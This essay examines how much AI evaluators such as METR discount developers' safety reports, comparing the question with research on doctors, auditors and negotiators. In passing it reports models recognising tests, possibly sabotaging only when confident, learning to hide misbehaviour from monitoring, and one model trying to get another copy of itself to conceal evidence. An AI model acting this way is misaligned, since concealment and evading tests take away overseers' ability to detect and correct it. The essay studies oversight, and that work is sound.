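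Like reporting bias, this error makes the model look safer, but it doesn't come from the developer's interests. An evaluator who corrects for it needs to correct independent results too. If the evaluator corrects only the developer's results, part of the discount comes from a false belief that independent tests don't have the same error.

Apollo could spot the problem because OpenAI gave it access to the model's reasoning. Without that access, it would have seen only the reassuring scores. Such access will become less useful if models reveal less in their written reasoning, as findings from Google and OpenAI suggest they may. UK AISI describes a related limit of its sabotage study, which might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when it is confident of success.

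Developers' safety reports sometimes omit a result because no suitable test exists yet. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. Outsiders didn't know this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it didn't yet exist. A critic who later noticed the omission in Google's release documents would be wrong to take it for concealment.

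### An average or only a range?

The cases can't be averaged into a single reporting bias, because they measure different things in different units and most have no numbers to compare. At best they give a loose range, from no visible disagreement about GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities to a developer score two and a half times the independent one on FrontierMath. FrontierMath is a poor guide to how much developers understate danger, because it is a mathematics benchmark they use to advertise their models and much of the gap has explanations other than bias.

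The cases are also not a random sample. Journalists are more likely to report a large disagreement than a close match, while developers may prefer to publish outside results that support their own. The first tendency would make developers' results look more biased and the second would make them look less so, and nobody knows which is stronger.

So no one can currently show that an evaluator is wrong to assume 5 points of bias on the invented index, or 2 points. It might not take many pairs of scores to tell which assumption is closer. If the gaps between developers' and evaluators' scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, 25 pairs would give the average gap to within about 2 points either way, while five pairs would leave a margin of more than 4. Developers and evaluators would have to choose the models and tests before seeing any results, use the same version and settings, and publish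 every pair. They would also need some tests that models can't easily recognise, because otherwise the average gap would still miss any error that both sets of scores shared.

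## How do AI evaluators treat what developers tell them?

Evaluators don't publish estimates of how biased they assume developers' reports to be. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten evaluation specialists, but asked them how evaluators should report their work, not how much they believe developers. This section therefore relies on written records, mainly reviews in which an evaluator accepts or disputes a developer's argument. METR wrote most of these reviews, so they are better evidence of METR's habits than of evaluators' habits in general.

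### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Besides the 2025 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR has reviewed two of Anthropic's arguments about a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that the model will sabotage the work of Anthropic or its customers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that the model could cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research.

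| Anthropic's claim | What METR saw in private | METR's conclusion | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and 4.1: sabotage risk is very low | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, staff interviews | Agreed | The models might pursue bad aims without reasoning about them in writing |
| Opus 4.6: sabotage risk is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed overall, uncertain about one of four key claims | The model may recognise tests, and little evidence shows the limits of its abilities |
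| Opus 4.6: risk from automated research is very low | Survey questions, internal monitoring results, internal review | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate | The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees |

METR agreed with all three conclusions, but relied less on Anthropic's evidence each time. In 2025, METR thought the report's evidence was strong enough to support the conclusion. For the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it doubted Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from the company's tests. It also wrote that it was more confident overall because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

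On automated research, METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field, supported Anthropic's conclusion. In terms of the earlier formula, METR gave the report a small weight. A count of accepted and rejected conclusions would miss this large discount.

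The discount seems warranted, given the survey's design. Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

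Of the 16 employees, three initially thought such a replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR pointed out that employees might feel more pressure to reassure in a conversation than in a survey, though it had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case.

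Following up only the alarming answers can bias a survey even without pressure on employees to change them. Suppose that 4 of 16 employees believe a model meets the threshold, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Then 3 of the 4 believers and 3 of the 12 doubters answer yes. If the company asks only those 6 again and they all answer correctly, 3 yes answers remain instead of 4, because the believer who said no by mistake isn't asked again.

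### Doubts about method and doubts about motive

METR sorts its objections to Anthropic's reports into weak reasoning and inadequate information, with no category for bad faith. It comes closest to questioning Anthropic's motives when it discusses the wording of the employee survey. The survey opened by telling employees that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and a heading over the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might nudge employees to understate what the model could do.

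METR identified the words that could cause the problem and recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option for chances below 1 percent. Anthropic can make these changes even though it can't stop having an interest in the result. A naïve cynic would have reasoned instead that Anthropic must have slanted the result because it wanted a reassuring one.

While reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR also dropped three minor objections and downgraded a more serious one after private explanations from the company. One of the three concerned a test of whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it. Anthropic had reported that its testers hadn't drawn out the model's full ability, but hadn't given the score. When METR asked, Anthropic said the score was low, and METR withdrew the objection. A low score suited Anthropic, so a reviewer who expected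 self-serving answers would have been slower to accept it.

Anthropic also told METR that a test of covert misbehaviour had methodological faults, and that Opus 4.6 had probably done worse on it than the report stated, which made the model look less dangerous. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to misbehave unnoticed, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered faults in Anthropic's other experiments. It treated the mistake as a sign of noise, which is a reason to give less weight to both alarming and reassuring results.

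METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol might look more cynical. OpenAI had shared incidents in which the model misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported these incidents, because the company would then probably notice worse behaviour too. But METR added that it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they could have learned to avoid detection. A developer might object that it gets credit for reporting misbehaviour now but will face more suspicion if it has less to report later.

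METR, though, suspects the model rather than OpenAI. An evaluator with deep access to the company's monitoring could investigate whether misbehaviour had become rarer or only harder to see. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research's main reservation about GPT-5.5 was also about the model, which often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's warning that its sabotage study might miss a sophisticated model was not about the developer's honesty either.

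An evaluator can also guard against bias from a developer's interests without estimating how strong those interests are. SecureBio keeps some of its test tasks private and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on its other tasks. If a model scores 50 percent on a dangerous-biology test that its developer may have seen but 60 percent on equally hard private tasks, the gap suggests that the first score understates the danger, perhaps because of how the developer trained the model. SecureBio can make this comparison for every developer, including those it trusts.

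The lack of accusations in these reviews is still only weak evidence about what evaluators believe, because they write under non-disclosure agreements and the developer reads the text before publication. An evaluator who privately suspected spin would have good reason to present that suspicion as a complaint about survey wording. Suspicion might also determine which claims an evaluator checks most closely, and readers couldn't tell this from the finished review. The reviews are evidence that METR can justify its published doubts without questioning the developer's motives, but its evaluators may still be somewhat cynical in private.

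Commentators and campaigners can be blunter. On wunan's page on the forum LessWrong, one commenter "just" didn't believe Anthropic's report that the median heavy user of a model felt it had made them about twice as productive. The commenter had a methodological reason, since earlier research by METR had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. The disbelief also doesn't fit the usual charge that developers make their models sound safer than they are, because a large boost to research makes a model look more dangerous. The Midas Project's accusations against OpenAI come closer to distrust of a company, but a watchdog looks for broken promises and has no duty to weigh all the evidence. Neither example is good evidence of what evaluators with privileged access believe.

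### Assurances that METR couldn't check

Evaluators can also discount developers' statements too little, and METR accepted several that it had little means of checking. For the 2025 review, it asked Anthropic to respond to ten assumptions about its models. One was that Anthropic hadn't trained the model in a way that silently reduced a dangerous ability. Another was that Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent.

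METR then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact other staff privately. METR had managed to interview only one employee by the time it published the review, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers.

One interview is a weak check. Suppose a company gives an evaluator a wrong answer, and one in five of the employees available for interview would know it was wrong. A single interview has a 20 percent chance of exposing the error, while ten interviews with randomly chosen employees have an 89 percent chance. Interviewing volunteers might expose the error more often if people with something to report are keener to take part, or less often if loyal employees are keener.

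METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods) from Opus 4's predecessor to Opus 4. It considered these estimates especially important for judging the model's capabilities. It again had to rely on Anthropic's answer when it asked whether any employee had reported a concern about the safety report.

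Asking for details did expose one error. Anthropic had told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide misbehaviour, as Google later found in its own training run. When METR asked for more information, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

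The original answer had erred in Anthropic's favour, so METR would have been wrong to take it at face value. But Anthropic found the evidence itself, and the staff who first answered may not have known about it. METR had asked for further details in five areas that it chose for their importance, so one changed answer out of five doesn't give an error rate for the company's other statements.

METR repeated another mistaken statement in its own work. In March 2026, it wrote that all five employees who gave alarming answers to the Opus 4.6 survey had changed them after Anthropic followed up. By METR's May review, Anthropic had told it that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50 percent and one missing answer, which Anthropic had counted as a no. The error was small and METR already thought the survey weak, but for two months its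 account was slightly too favourable to Anthropic.

In November 2025, METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement. It could check part of this itself by measuring the model's time horizon, which it estimated at 162 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. It also stated that OpenAI had made no changes to the model's architecture or training incentives that were critical to the risk. An evaluator can't observe such changes by using a model, so METR presumably had to rely on what OpenAI told it.

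Evaluators can replace some of this trust with direct tests. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its AI agents. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Most security systems have vulnerabilities, so these findings don't show that either company misled anyone. But an evaluator that had assumed the monitoring was sound would have been too trusting.

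### Why an evaluator might go easy on a developer

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models that METR tested between March 2023 and September 2026. METR partnered with the developer on 12 of them, including all those on American companies' models. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which release models that anyone can download. If METR fell out with OpenAI or Anthropic, it could still test their public products, but it might lose access to unreleased models and internal documents.

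METR is under less financial pressure because it takes no payment for this work and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Other evaluators accept payment from OpenAI, which says that payment never depends on the results. But an evaluator that hopes for another contract still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Developers also have some control over what evaluators publish. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The contract excerpts that OpenAI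 has published make the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator may need permission even to explain its constraints.

Anthropic had the power to veto both of METR's reviews of its claims about Opus 4.6 but didn't use it. METR made only one change, rewording a minor objection to reveal less about how the model's training differed from its predecessor's. METR says it wants future agreements to let developers remove sensitive information but not block a whole review.

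Even if a developer never uses its veto, the veto can influence a review if the evaluator softens its criticism to avoid being blocked. Blocking reviews would also distort the public record. Suppose an evaluator writes seven favourable reviews and three critical ones, and developers block two of the critical ones. Of the eight reviews that readers see, 88 percent would be favourable, compared with 70 percent of all ten. Nothing suggests that this has happened to METR. Anthropic also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so readers would have noticed if it had not been published.

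METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR said none had editorial control. METR also said that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, much as METR has to trust developers about things it can't see.

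Lack of time may also make an evaluator rely more on the developer. METR sent Anthropic a draft of its Opus 4.6 sabotage review two weeks after receiving the company's report, whereas the 2025 review took about ten weeks from start to publication. Some experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed said the time an evaluation needs often conflicts with a company's wish to release its model quickly. But a hurried evaluator won't necessarily be lenient, because it can draw narrower conclusions instead.

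Negotiation makes the final reviews look milder than the evaluator's first impressions. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review contained 6 significant objections and 17 minor ones, while the published version contained 3 and 9. METR also removed two significant objections and six minor ones from its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report after Anthropic revised the report. Many of these objections disappeared because Anthropic improved its reports, which is a good outcome, but a reader who sees only the final version of a review can't tell whether the developer fixed a fault or the evaluator decided not to press it. In 2026, METR made it easier to tell the difference by publishing its reviews of both the original and the revised reports.

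### What evaluation reports leave out

Readers can judge whether an evaluator was too trusting only if the evaluator says what it assumed. Of the seven outside reports that Staufer and colleagues scored, three gave no account of their assumptions and four gave a minimal one. Three gave minimal information about the evaluators' access and resources, and four gave none. A reader of those four couldn't tell whether the evaluators had measured something themselves or accepted the developer's account of it.

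Conflicts of interest are even harder to see. Only three of the study's 20 reports gave any details of them, and those details were mostly about people hired to provide a human score for comparison, rather than the evaluators. Only four reports stated whether they had gone through peer review or another quality check before publication. Experts interviewed for the study said people currently judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and impressions of their work.

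We can't tell from these omissions whether the evaluators were too trusting or too suspicious, because the study scored what they disclosed, not how well they did the work. Its sample ends in February 2025. METR's later reviews of Anthropic's reports include a timeline, Anthropic's rights over publication and a list of the private evidence. The 2025 review also reproduces all ten assumptions, though not Anthropic's answers.

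More detailed reviews are still scarce and cover an unrepresentative set of companies. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of developers' risk reports, and all five concerned Anthropic. A company that invites an outsider to criticise its reasoning in public probably expects to do fairly well. METR's agreement with Anthropic's conclusions is therefore a poor guide to how it would treat a developer that had never invited such criticism.

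## Do auditors and expert readers in other fields discount too much or too little?

We can't tell from METR's reviews whether its discounts were the right size, because nobody knows how far the developers' reports err. In some other fields, researchers know the true value because they set it themselves or sent someone to measure it again. Their results show too much discounting in some cases and too little in others.

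### Buyers who refused a good deal

In *Cynicism in negotiation*, Ert, Creary and Bazerman (2014) had Harvard students play a card game. The seller draws two cards from a deck numbered 1 to 100, and the buyer sees only the lower one. The buyer can pay 100 experimental dollars, worth five cents each, to receive the sum of the two numbers. The seller earns 100 if the buyer accepts and nothing otherwise.

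In the round the researchers focused on, the lower card was always 40. The other card was equally likely to be any number from 41 to 100, so the pair was worth 110.5 on average, and buying it made a profit two-thirds of the time. The seller couldn't change the cards or the price. A buyer who wanted to maximise expected earnings should therefore have bought even without believing anything the seller said.

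When a computer played the seller and sent no messages, 38 of 48 buyers (79 percent) accepted. When a human seller had a minute to persuade them by text, only 17 of 38 (45 percent) did. Six sellers gave values that left the buyer no profit, so a few of the refusals made sense. But among buyers whose seller named no value, or truthfully named a profitable one, only 15 of 30 bought.

A second study used only human sellers, to test whether buyers distrusted the sellers themselves or their attempts to persuade. Without messages, 33 of 44 buyers (75 percent) accepted, and with messages, 23 of 42 (55 percent) did. This result is less secure than the first because its p-value of .035 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. In another round, with a different lower card, the gap was smaller when buying was worthwhile (88 against 80 percent). The sellers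 didn't expect messages to hurt sales, and 34 of the 44 who couldn't send them would have liked to.

The buyers were too suspicious. Of the 21 sellers who named a value for the hidden card, 19 (90 percent) told the truth. Buyers who heard a value would have earned about 8 experimental dollars more on average if they had believed it.

However, the 90 percent partly reflects the deck, since most sellers held good cards and had no reason to lie. Of the five who named a value and held a pair worth less than 100, two lied. Suppose instead that only 20 sellers in 100 had good cards and said so, and that the other 80 lied at the same rate, 40 percent. Then only 20 of the 52 sellers who promised a profit would be telling the truth. So an evaluator can't use the game to decide how often to believe AI developers without some idea of how many have unsafe models.

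The instructions may also have made the buyers more suspicious, because everyone was told that there were "no rules regarding true or false information". AI developers, by contrast, have legal duties not to mislead, at least about catastrophic risk.

### How doctors read industry-funded trials

Doctors who read a drug company's trial are in much the same position as people who read a developer's safety report. They know the company has an interest in the result, and they can see some but not all of its methods. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues studied this in a randomised experiment published in 2012, *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*.

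The researchers invited 503 American internists, specialists in adult medicine, and 269 took part. Each doctor read three short summaries of invented trials of invented drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina, according to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*. The researchers varied the quality of the trials' methods over three levels. They also varied the funding statement, so that some summaries named a large drug company, some named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government funder, and some had no funding statement.

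The doctors recognised good methods and gave them a lot of weight, but they also marked trials down for industry funding. The odds that a doctor would be more willing to prescribe the drug were 0.52 times as high for an industry-funded trial as for an NIH-funded trial of the same quality, and 0.68 times as high as when the summary didn't mention funding. If 50 percent of doctors gave the NIH trial at least a certain score for willingness to prescribe, about 34 percent would give the industry trial at least that score. The discount was similar for weak and strong methods.

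Participants knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). Some may have acted more sceptically than they would at work because scepticism seemed to be the right answer. Other experiments have found less scepticism. In a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, disclosing industry funding didn't change how reliable or relevant they thought a trial was, though they read the summary more critically when it reported that the drug worked. A trial with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence.

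Whether the American doctors discounted too much depends on how biased industry trials are. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined studies that compared industry-sponsored research with other research on drugs and medical devices. Industry studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also agreed less often with their results.

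Yet industry studies did no worse on the standard checks of method, and they did better on blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. The checks didn't detect whatever made the industry results more favourable. Readers who discount a study just as much when its visible methods are better may be reacting only to the motive behind it, but in medicine that discount may be partly justified.

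Comparing the doctors' discount with the sponsorship effect requires some assumptions. Suppose half of all new drugs work and an independent trial is right 80 percent of the time. Half of all independent trials will then be favourable, and after a favourable one the drug has an 80 percent chance of working. Suppose also that sponsorship raises the share of favourable trials from 50 to 63.5 percent by turning the same fraction of unfavourable results favourable whether or not the drug works. After a favourable industry trial, the drug then has a 67 percent chance of working. The table repeats the calculation for less and more accurate trials.

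| Accuracy of an independent trial | Chance the drug works after a favourable independent trial | Chance after a favourable industry trial | Odds after the industry trial, as a multiple of the odds after the independent one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 61% | 0.68 |
| 80% | 80% | 67% | 0.51 |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 0.30 |

The doctors' figure of 0.52 is well within this range. It measures willingness to prescribe, not belief that a drug works, so its match with the middle row is a coincidence. But the sponsorship effect is large enough that a discount of roughly this size could be warranted.

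The discount could also be too large. Companies may pick more promising drugs to test, in which case part of the 27 percent isn't bias. Jeffrey Drazen, then the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued in the editorial *Believe the data* that readers should judge a trial by its design and data instead of its funding. That is good advice when readers can see everything that matters, but as The Incidental Economist points out, they usually can't see whether a company withheld data or left other trials unpublished. If companies do this more than other funders, some discount is rational, but how much is unclear.

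### Advisers who declare their interest

In the best-known experiments on disclosed conflicts of interest, people discounted too little. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had students estimate the value of jars of coins. These estimators saw each jar briefly from about three feet away and got a written suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely. Estimators were paid more for accurate estimates. Some advisers were also paid more when the estimator was accurate, but others were paid more when the estimate was too high. In one version, estimators saw a note in large bold type disclosing that incentive.

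With the note, advisers suggested $24.16 on average, compared with $20.16 without it and $16.48 when they were paid for accuracy. Estimators discounted the suggestions more when they saw the note, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69.

These figures come from Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. The average jar held $18.16, and estimators who saw the note guessed $18.14 on average, but this close match is not evidence that they discounted the advice by the right amount. Individual guesses were still far off. The advisers paid for accuracy had underestimated the jars, so inflated advice moved some estimates closer to the truth by accident.

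A follow-up with 261 participants avoided much of this problem by using houses near the Carnegie Mellon campus, whose sale prices people could judge better. The average house had sold for about $190,400. Advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand, and each advised the same estimator for four rounds.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
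|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | About $204,500 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Average amount estimators took off | Under $1,000 | $11,216 | $25,609 |
| Average estimate | About $203,000 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

Advisers who disclosed their interest gave suggestions about $51,000 higher than impartial advice. Estimators subtracted about half of that. Disclosure made these estimators discount more than those who didn't know about the conflict, but they earned over a third less.

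Readers may find it hard to ignore a number even when they know its source wants to mislead them. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some read a warning that whoever supplied the suggestion wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The warnings had no significant effect, and the students' answers still moved towards the suggestion. An evaluator who reads a developer's score and then decides how much to take off could make the same mistake. Writing down an estimate before reading the developer's report might help.

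People may also look for the wrong kind of bias. Cain says that most people think of conflicts of interest as deliberate corruption, although much of the bias is unintentional. Someone who decides that an adviser is honest may therefore discount the advice too little. Similarly, patients accept that doctors in general are open to influence, but few can imagine it of their own doctor. Unlike naïve cynics, these patients suspect too little bias, at least in someone they know.

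Cain and Banker (2020) note in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that laboratory experiments disagree on whether disclosure backfires, and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms might reduce the harm. But they argue that the experiments with encouraging results often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

### Overlooking what a silent seller knows

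People can also be too trusting when nobody tries to persuade them. Ert and colleagues contrast their card game with a well-known exercise in which someone bids for a company. The company is worth anywhere from 0 to 100 dollars to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50 percent more than that to the bidder. Only the owner knows the exact value.

The typical bid is about 50 dollars. It loses money on average, though it looks sensible because the company is worth 50 to its owner on average and 75 to the bidder. The owner accepts only if the company is worth less than 50 to them, so the companies sold at that price are worth an average of 25 to their owners and 37.50 to the bidder, who loses 12.50. The bidder can expect to lose a quarter of any accepted bid, however low, so the best choice is not to bid, which people find surprisingly hard to learn.

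The experiments by Jin and colleagues show the same weakness when information is withheld. In their game, senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough of this silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders seem to have taken advantage of this, because how much they withheld depended on their expectations of how receivers would react, which were accurate on average.

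In the card game, buyers were too suspicious even though the seller's interest couldn't affect what they received. In the company exercise, the owner's interest decided which companies were for sale, and bidders overlooked it. Perhaps people react more to visible persuasion than to hidden selection. If AI evaluators do the same, they will doubt a developer's confident prose too much and worry too little about the tests the developer chose not to run. None of these experiments tested that idea directly, and it can't explain all the results, because people discounted the advisers' inflated suggestions too little even though those were visible.

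### Auditors whom the audited firm pays

Outside checkers can produce biased reports too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this arrangement for some plants in a two-year experiment (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

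The experiment covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings had been accurate. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59 percent did. So of every 93 plants reported as compliant, at most 41 were. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

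The researchers changed several things at once, so their main comparison can't separate the effect of central payment from that of the repeat measurements. They also studied what auditors reported, not what officials believed, but an official who took the old reports at face value would have discounted them far too little. Some AI evaluators also accept payment from the developers they assess, and developers can often choose their evaluators, so a reader may need to discount the outside report as well as the developer's.

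### Neutrality or doubt in financial audit

Financial auditors have argued for years about how much professional scepticism to apply to a company's own figures. Supporters of neutrality think an auditor should start by neither believing nor disbelieving the managers, while supporters of presumptive doubt want the auditor to assume some dishonesty until the evidence suggests otherwise. Auditing standards have traditionally leaned towards neutrality, though they require more scepticism where the risk of fraud is higher.

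Roughly speaking, a strictly neutral auditor starts by assuming no bias, while a doubtful one starts by assuming a bias of, say, 5 points. If companies inflate their results by 2 points on average, the neutral auditor discounts too little and the doubtful one too much. The argument between the two attitudes can't be settled without an estimate of the actual bias.

In *Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (2014), Luc Quadackers, Tom Groot and Arnold Wright used separate questionnaires to measure neutral scepticism and general distrust of other people in 96 auditors from a large Dutch firm. In their experiment, distrust better predicted sceptical judgements about a client, especially when the client looked risky. They took this as support for presumptive doubt, but the result doesn't show that distrustful auditors' judgements are more accurate.

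Evidence from audits suggests that auditors check too little more often than too much. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, found that auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46 percent of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. The board deliberately inspects many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Some of these failures may also come from haste or poor technique rather than trust in managers.

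The accounting scandals of the early 2000s happened at least partly because auditors and analysts doubted companies too little. Enron had overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, neither corrected nor exposed the errors. At the time, many audit firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, often from the same clients. Less than a month before Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 stock analysts who followed it still recommended buying its shares, according to Cain. The analysts' banks wanted Enron's business. But these scandals are extreme cases, and the many companies whose auditors rightly trusted them attract little attention.

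Auditors' supervisors may discourage doubt as well. Joseph Brazel and colleagues found in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2016) that supervisors gave lower ratings to auditors who had good reason to investigate a suspicious figure but found nothing wrong. An auditor who expects this will investigate less, even if the firm officially praises scepticism.

### What predicts the direction of the error

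*Naïveté and Cynicism in Negotiations and Other Competitive Contexts* (Tsay, Shu and Bazerman, 2011) reviews research on people who expect too little self-interest in others and people who expect too much. *Cynicism is bad for business* (Fradera, 2011) summarises the conditions the review associates with cynicism. Newcomers to negotiation are more likely to think it is always competitive. People are more suspicious of an offer when they know it comes from a sales expert, and they expect more misrepresentation from those with power and hidden information. They also judge a group by its least trustworthy member.

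Most of these conditions apply to AI. Developers have more information than their readers, employ professional communicators, and differ in how carefully they test. A reader who judges the whole industry by its worst report will discount the best ones too much. But financial auditors also face powerful managers who know things they don't, and auditors seem to err towards trust. The conditions may predict what people suspect better than how they act on it when acting has downsides for them.

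Feedback could explain part of the difference, since people who refuse to trust others rarely find out when trust would have been justified. Suppose a buyer accepts ten bad offers and rejects ten good ones. If the buyer later discovers that eight of the purchases were bad, but never learns that the rejected offers were good, every mistake the buyer knows about comes from trusting too much, and the buyer will become more suspicious than the facts justify.

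Auditors get nearly the opposite feedback, which encourages them to doubt too little. A supervisor can count the hours spent on an investigation that finds nothing, but a false figure that the auditor accepts may never be discovered. Feedback also doesn't always correct errors quickly. In the coin and house experiments, estimators did no better once they began to learn the true values, though they had only two or three rounds to use the information.

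The kind of answer people have to give may also matter. Buyers in the card game could refuse, and many did. Estimators had to write down a figure, and the adviser's suggestion was the obvious place to start. An AI evaluator does both kinds of task, so the same person might discount a developer's score too little and then be too reluctant to recommend release.

### The closest match to AI evaluation

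Financial auditors are the closest match for evaluators with privileged access. Both are specialists who deal repeatedly with a few companies, rely on those companies for documents and explanations, and gain from staying on good terms with them. Auditors can also come to identify with a client. Under these conditions, auditors seem more often to doubt clients too little than too much, and METR ran the same risk when it accepted assurances it couldn't check.

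Auditors are an imperfect comparison for AI evaluators. Unlike an auditor, METR takes no payment from the developers it evaluates, and its reviewers publish their objections, whereas an auditor's doubts mostly stay in private working papers. An auditor can also check a company's accounts against bank statements and invoices. Evaluators have fewer independent records to consult, so they are justified in discounting a developer's results more than an auditor would need to discount a company's accounts.

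The doctors are a better comparison for people who have only the system card. Both groups read a finished report from an organisation with a known interest in the results, and neither has to stay on good terms with it. The American doctors' discount was substantial but not clearly excessive, and other doctors barely discounted at all. The direction of the bias may be harder to tell in a system card, because a flattering score can be high or low.

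The hidden-card game is the clearest evidence of excessive discounting, but it resembles AI evaluation least. Its buyers knew the exact odds, and the seller couldn't change what they were buying. An AI developer decides which tests to run, how much effort to put into them and what to publish, which gives evaluators a reason to discount its results that the card buyers didn't have.

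## Does stressing a shared goal reduce discounting, and does it improve judgement?

Telling an evaluator that a developer is a partner doesn't change how the developer ran its tests. If the evaluator then discounts the developer's results less, its judgement improves only when the original discount was too large. New evidence can correct a discount that was too large or too small. Partnerships between evaluators and developers usually combine friendly language, new evidence, personal ties and the evaluator's hope of being invited back.

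### Common interests, framing and closeness

Suppose Anna and Ben now cook in a restaurant. If they split the tips equally, they have a common interest in a good dinner. If the manager calls them a team but pays a bonus to whichever cook the customers praise, the manager has given them little more than a statement that they share a goal. If they have been friends for years, they are close regardless of who gets the bonus.

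Only the manager's statement is shared-goal framing. It may change what Anna expects Ben to claim, but he can still earn the bonus by claiming too much. Splitting the tips removes that incentive, so Anna would be right to discount his account less. Friendship should make her guesses more accurate, because she knows how Ben talks about his work, but it could also worsen her judgement if she dislikes contradicting him.

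An AI developer and its evaluator share an interest in avoiding a disaster, but the evaluator doesn't get the income from an early release.

### What the experiments measured

The best evidence that words alone can change expectations comes from experiments with games. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross used a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. People cooperated much more often when the researchers called it the Community Game than when they called it the Wall Street Game, though the payoffs were the same. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found a similar effect in 2012, but it vanished when only one player had a choice. They concluded that the name changes what players expect of each other, not how much they want to cooperate.

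Shared-goal framing would also have to work by changing expectations. In these games, expecting cooperation can help bring it about, because people who expect others to cooperate are more likely to cooperate themselves. But a reader's expectations don't change a developer's published score.

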